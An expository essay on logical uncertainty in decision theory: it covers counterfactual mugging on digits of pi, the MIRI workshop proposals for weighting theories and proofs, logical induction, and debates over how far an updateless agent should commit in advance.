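In January 2026, a commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* suggested that a framework called MUPI avoids logical counterfactuals. A MUPI agent is uncertain which universe it is in, and so which policy it is running. When it considers an action, it updates its beliefs about both as if it had learned that it took the action. In 2021, Demski argued that almost any decision theory that treats actions as information in this way will fail Troll Bridge if the agent also becomes certain of whatever it proves.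 MUPI predicts by weighing programs and doesn't search for proofs, so it is unclear whether the argument applies to it. Another comment in the same discussion listed researchers' positions on decision theory and still quoted the 2021 admission for Demski.

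## Deciding when the arithmetic itself is uncertain

A predictor may also make an offer that depends on a mathematical fact unrelated to the agent's program. Such offers are based on counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Nesov published in 2009 that uses a physical coin. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she pays you $10,000, provided that you would have paid the $100 on tails. Suppose you know these rules and the coin has landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays. UDT judges policies from a fixed prior, so it pays.

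Later that year, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because a certain digit is odd, and would have paid you $10,000 had it been even and had you been someone who pays. If you haven't calculated the digit and consider both cases equally likely, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

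and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know that the digit is odd, paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing. Between these extremes, paying looks better as long as your probability that the digit is odd is below 100/101, or about 99%.

Many people who would pay when the coin is physical hesitate when a digit replaces it, because the coin could have landed heads but the digit could not have been even. Nesov thinks this intuition is wrong. In both cases, someone who doesn't yet know the result can consider what to do under each possibility.

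### What the predictor has to work out

If the digit is even, the predictor has to decide whether you would have paid had it been odd, so she now needs a logical counterfactual too. Nesov suggests that she edit your program. Suppose your program calculates the digit and does not pay if the digit is odd. She replaces the calculation with the answer "odd", runs the edited program and finds that it does not pay. This involves no contradiction, because the edited program is an ordinary program that differs slightly from yours.

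The method works only if the program uses the fact at a definite place. A reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit would get 38, but someone who multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3 and would still get 39. Nesov accepts that it would be much harder to edit a mind so that 1 became even, since so much else depends on 1 being odd, but he thinks a distant digit of pi is easy to isolate.

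Wei Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what you would have done if the digit had been odd. The answer depends on how the predictor's program works, and an agent that knew her program would rewrite itself to get whatever result she rewards. The difficulty disappears if she only asks what you would do after being *told* that the digit was odd, because she can then run your program on that input.

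Dai also noticed that an agent facing such a predictor can't tell whether it is the original or the edited copy. When its calculation returns "odd", either the digit is odd or the predictor has inserted that answer. The agent should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. This is a good reason to pay because it doesn't require the agent to care about impossible worlds. But it doesn't apply if the predictor studies the agent's code without running an edited copy.

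### An agent that builds its successor

Suppose an agent that can't yet calculate the digit has to write the program that will face the predictor. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that the agent only has to decide whether the program will pay, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. The agent takes the bet by writing a program that pays. But the program has enough computing power to find the digit, so to the program, the predictor's request is like a demand for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

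Participants discussed this conflict at a September 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies decision theory and the foundations of AI. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an agent too weak to compute the digit should pay, and an agent that finds the digit obvious should refuse. Yet a weak agent asked to write a strong one would write one that pays, so a strong agent that refuses is not the agent its designer would have wanted.

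The participants looked for an agent that would pay in counterfactual mugging but still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet. Such an agent would keep using the probabilities its designers assigned when they didn't know the digit. No single reference theory can supply these probabilities, because even Q proves the correct digit. The participants therefore tried to assign weights to many theories, including some the designers didn't yet know to be inconsistent.

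### Three ways to weigh theories

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano had already found a way to distribute probability over all consistent theories. Their method follows a path through a tree like Soare's, in which each fork adds a sentence or its negation. Unlike Soare's, it starts with no axioms and chooses at random when neither branch leads to a contradiction. If each choice is fair, the nth sentence, if consistent, ends up in the theory with probability at least 2^−n, so every consistent theory with finitely many axioms gets positive probability. The method also gives sensible conditional probabilities, such as the probability of Con(PA) given PA.

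But every theory in this collection that contains Q also contains the correct digit. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a later proposal that failed for a similar reason. It did not distinguish ignorance about which logical theory holds from ignorance about the results of computations.

The workshop participants tried relaxing the test to require only that the axioms have no *short* proof of a contradiction. A theory with the wrong digit can pass this test if refuting the digit takes a long calculation. However, the process can get stuck if adding A to the axioms and adding not-A both lead to short proofs of a contradiction. Combining the two gives a proof of a contradiction from the original axioms, but it is about twice as long, so it may have been over the test's length limit. One could go back and adjust the earlier probabilities, but they might then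 keep oscillating.

Next, the participants tried scoring complete theories, consistent or not, by how well they meet a collection of local requirements. One such requirement is that a theory containing A and A → B must contain B. The *quality* of a theory is the probability that it meets a randomly chosen requirement, so consistent theories have quality 1. The quality of a sentence is that of the best theory containing it. Under this definition, A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A, which means that some best theory containing A also contains B.

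This definition makes PA counterfactually imply both Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA), since PA is consistent with each of them and both combinations have quality 1. We could require instead that *every* best theory containing A also contain B, but then PA would imply neither. A predictor using that stricter definition would get no answer whenever the best theories disagreed about what the agent would do.

The third attempt, which worked, assigns weights to proofs. We generate strings at random in some theory, with shorter strings more likely, and keep those that are valid proofs. To estimate what action a leads to, we look only at proofs of sentences of the form A()=a → U()=u. The probability of a particular payoff u is the weight of the proofs with that u, divided by the total weight of all these proofs.

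For the action the agent takes, a sound theory proves only the true payoff, which therefore gets probability 1. For other actions, spurious proofs also have weight. Suppose each extra symbol halves a proof's weight, the genuine proof has 100 symbols, and the only spurious proof that matters has 110. The genuine payoff then gets a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. As with other criteria based on proof length, rewriting the axioms can change the result.

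This method doesn't require the theory to be consistent. Let T-even be PA with the axiom that the digit is even, and T-odd be PA with the axiom that it is odd. One of these theories is inconsistent and proves everything, but if the digit is hard to calculate, the proofs that use the contradiction are long and have little weight. Short proofs in T-even show that a policy of paying earns $10,000, and short proofs in T-odd show that it loses $100. If we give the theories equal weight, paying is again worth $4,950.

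Sampling can't get stuck as the first method did, because it doesn't have to extend a theory one axiom at a time. It also doesn't make PA imply both Con(PA) and its negation, since PA proves neither. And the agent needs no oracle, because it can estimate the probabilities to any desired accuracy from finitely many proofs.

### Choosing a program to run

Equal weights cause trouble when someone offers an ordinary bet on the digit. Suppose you win $110 if it is even and lose $100 if it is odd. Accepting is worth $5 and declining is worth nothing. An agent that only compares these two answers accepts without calculating the digit, even if it has plenty of time. Calculating the digit wouldn't change its weights, so it would still accept even if the digit turned out to be odd.

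The remedy, which comes from Wei Dai, is for the agent to choose a program to run instead of an answer to return. With equal weights, three simple programs have these values:

| Program | Ordinary bet | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes without calculating | $5 | $4,950 |
| Calculate the digit, and say no if it is odd | $55 | $0 |
| Say no without calculating | $0 | $0 |

The second program is worth $55 in the ordinary bet because T-even proves that it accepts and wins $110, while T-odd proves that it declines. In counterfactual mugging it gets nothing in either theory. It refuses to pay if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, the predictor gives it nothing because it would have refused. An agent that chooses among these programs therefore calculates the digit before the ordinary bet but pays the predictor without calculating it. The workshop notes call this agent UDT1.5.

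In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski (2015) reaches a similar proposal from a different example. Sandy and a predictor bet on digits that neither can calculate yet. The predictor offers good odds but can't force Sandy to pay, and so bets only if she expects Sandy to pay after losing. If Sandy would treat a proof of the losing digit as a reason not to pay, the predictor won't bet. Sandy therefore has a practical reason to care about what she would do if the digit were different. Demski concedes that the predictor already has some notion of counterfactuals and may be forcing it on Sandy.

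Demski's proposal treats the discovery that a theory is inconsistent like an observation. The agent chooses in advance what to do after each possible series of discoveries. It assigns probabilities to these discoveries by pretending that contradictions turn up at random, for example with probability ¼ at the first step, ⅛ at the second and so on, so that any set of sentences has a probability of ½ of ever turning out to be inconsistent. Demski admits that this is a crude model of mathematics, but it lets the agent use what it learns without changing the probabilities it uses to judge its policy.

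### Whether the agent can know that the digit is hard

These methods rely on the contradiction being hard to find, and the agent may be unable to check that it is. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) works through a version in which the agent searches short proofs and the predictor searches medium-length ones, which are long enough to record the agent's entire run. Proving whether the digit is odd or even takes a long proof. For paying and for refusing, the agent adds up the payoffs it can prove for an odd digit and for an even one. A short proof shows that paying yields 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 in total. The agent finds no proof that refusing yields more, so it pays.

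However, the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It can't prove that the digit's value has no medium-length proof. If there is such a proof, the predictor could derive anything from the false supposition about the digit, including that the agent would have paid, and would reward even an agent that refuses. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that there is no medium-length proof of a contradiction, and it can't do this with short proofs.

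Another commenter replied that an agent could have good evidence that the digit is hard to compute, from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers rely on. This seems right, but the agent must be able to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it learns more.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for such uncertainty, because it requires you to be at least as sure of a theorem as of the axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) instead treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Meanwhile, a slow process lists the theorems of some theory, such as PA. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit. The traders are strategies that a program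 can generate in polynomial time, and exploiting the market means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Such prices are computable. For any one trader, an algorithm can find prices at which that trader neither buys nor sells. To handle every trader, the algorithm combines them into one large trader, includes more of them each day, and sets prices at which this combined trader makes no trades.

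The price of every theorem approaches $1, and the price of every sentence the theory refutes approaches $0. Prices can also become accurate long before a proof appears. Suppose nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of pi, and the market keeps selling "the nth digit is a 7" for 5 cents. A trader who bought one share for each n would earn an average of about 5 cents per share. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents as n increases. Similarly, if a program only returns numbers within a certain range, prices come to reflect this before each output is known. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents logical induction as a way to judge whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before anyone has a proof.

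Logical induction still requires choosing a reference theory, because someone has to decide which theorems the slow process lists. If it lists those of PA, the price of Con(PA) stays strictly between zero and $1 even in the limit, because PA doesn't settle that sentence. Checking more and more proofs without finding a contradiction won't make the market certain of Con(PA), and Garrabrant and colleagues cite a result that rules out a general method for reaching certainty this way. No computable process can approximate beliefs that are coherent, leave open whatever the axioms don't settle, and become certain of every statement about all numbers whose instances have all been confirmed. A designer who wants certainty about Con(PA) therefore has to add it as an axiom.

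The guarantees also mostly concern the long run. The algorithm is extremely slow, its early prices can be almost anything, and it doesn't select which questions are worth working on. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should give sensible answers to counterpossible questions, but that it is unclear whether logical inductors do.

### Bets about actions that nobody takes

An agent could use a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking that action, and then take the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can fail in the five-and-ten problem.

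Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will get less than if it takes the $5. The bets are conditional, so the market refunds any bet about an action the agent doesn't take. The agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate and the market refunds the bets about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Nobody else has enough money to correct the price. The market therefore meets the definition of a logical inductor while the agent takes the $5 every time.

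A commenter pointed out that a market can avoid this mistake if its probabilities always satisfy simple logical relations and it gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved. But this fix may not work beyond the example. Logical induction is supposed to help when the agent can't prove what an action leads to, and then there may be no proof that would show the trader is wrong.

If the agent sometimes takes an action at random, bets about the action do pay out, and the market learns what happens on those occasions. But these results may mislead the agent. Suppose it gets slightly more for taking the $10 bill than the $5 bill, but gets a much larger reward if a predictor who shares its beliefs expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't foresee the agent's random choices, so her prediction doesn't depend on which bill it takes at random. The agent learns that the $10 bill is always slightly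 better, so it takes that bill nearly every time and misses the larger reward.

Logical inductors also do badly in counterfactual mugging. The same post describes an agent that knows a hidden bit that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing from the prediction, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer change what it would have done. It learns to take the $10 in both cases and never gets the large reward. UDT would solve this by returning to its prior and choosing a policy for both values of the bit, but a logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs by updating a prior that it could return to.

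### How far back to go

Demski's answer in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) is to let an early stage of the logical inductor choose a policy, which can then use the beliefs of a later stage. This is close to UDT1.5, which also commits to a program before it knows the digit. The agent pays in counterfactual mugging if the digit is too hard for the early stage. It also does well when it can simulate its predictor, provided that she has time to work out which policy the early stage will choose. (It still fails Troll Bridge.)

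The designer has to decide how early in its reasoning the agent should choose its policy. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are so poor that it may pick a terrible policy, and if it chooses too late, it already knows the digit. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about this. He also concludes more generally that each stage of reasoning has its own account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and that no single account is the correct one.

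*Two Types of Updatelessness* illustrates the difficulty with a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Checking for small divisors changes the odds, as does every further test, and it is unclear how many tests the agent should use before it decides whether to pay. The post also compares counterfactual mugging with a case where the agent can simulate its predictor, and an agent that ignores the prediction ends up richer itself. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to a possible version of the agent that it no longer believes in, so the case for paying depends much more on which early probabilities one trusts.

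How the predictor chose her question also matters. If she picked a digit without looking, she was as likely to owe you money as to ask for it. But she might search for complicated false statements and tell you each time that she would have paid you if the statement had been true. She would then never pay you, so a policy of paying her would only lose money, however unsure you were about each statement. The early probabilities therefore need to cover the predictor's method as well as the digit.

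*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski and colleagues, contains the most developed recent treatment of the problem. It describes a mugging that uses a coin of unknown bias. The predictor first shows you some practice tosses, then asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. If she decides whether to pay by asking what you would have done after seeing *these* practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and always pay, because the coin is fair on average. So whether you should use a piece of information depends on whether the predictor holds it fixed when she imagines you in the other case.

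This suggests that an agent could cope with bad early beliefs by using whatever it has calculated unless it has a specific reason not to. But nobody has yet made this idea precise for calculations. UDT needs probabilities for everything the agent might observe, and for an agent that keeps thinking, an observation amounts to its whole state of belief. A logical inductor has no probability for the sentence that lists all its current probabilities, because that sentence is far longer than any it has assigned a probability to.

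Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian Logical Induction* assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each change in prices counts as an ordinary update on learning the new prices. However, an agent can satisfy Eisenstat's conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, in which case any change is something it thought impossible. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions and conjecture that some version of them will be enough, but they have not proved this. Demski says that an earlier version of UDT for logical inductors, developed with Martín Soto, was not very good.

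Another approach drops the assumption that a rational agent knows every logical truth. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do this for agents that face problems such as bets on remote digits of pi. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note online by June 2026, combines their agents with Bayesian Logical Induction. The goal is to show that any incentive such an agent has to rewrite itself averages out to zero over time. The argument assumes either some special structure in the agent's choices or a commitment to explore, and exploration made the earlier agent miss its reward.

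Some people who worked on logical updatelessness now doubt that it is always desirable. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no very satisfactory way to implement it is in sight. Soto grants that an updateless policy is exactly what you need if you only want to do as well as possible according to your prior. But an agent that commits itself early may be stuck with a bad prior or fail to coordinate with others, so it may do worse on average in a complicated world. A designer could compromise by letting the agent update on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would pay when the coin is physical and refuse when the coin is a digit of pi that it can calculate. It would lose money if predictors often made offers that depended on such digits, but it would never have to act as if it didn't know something it had already proved.
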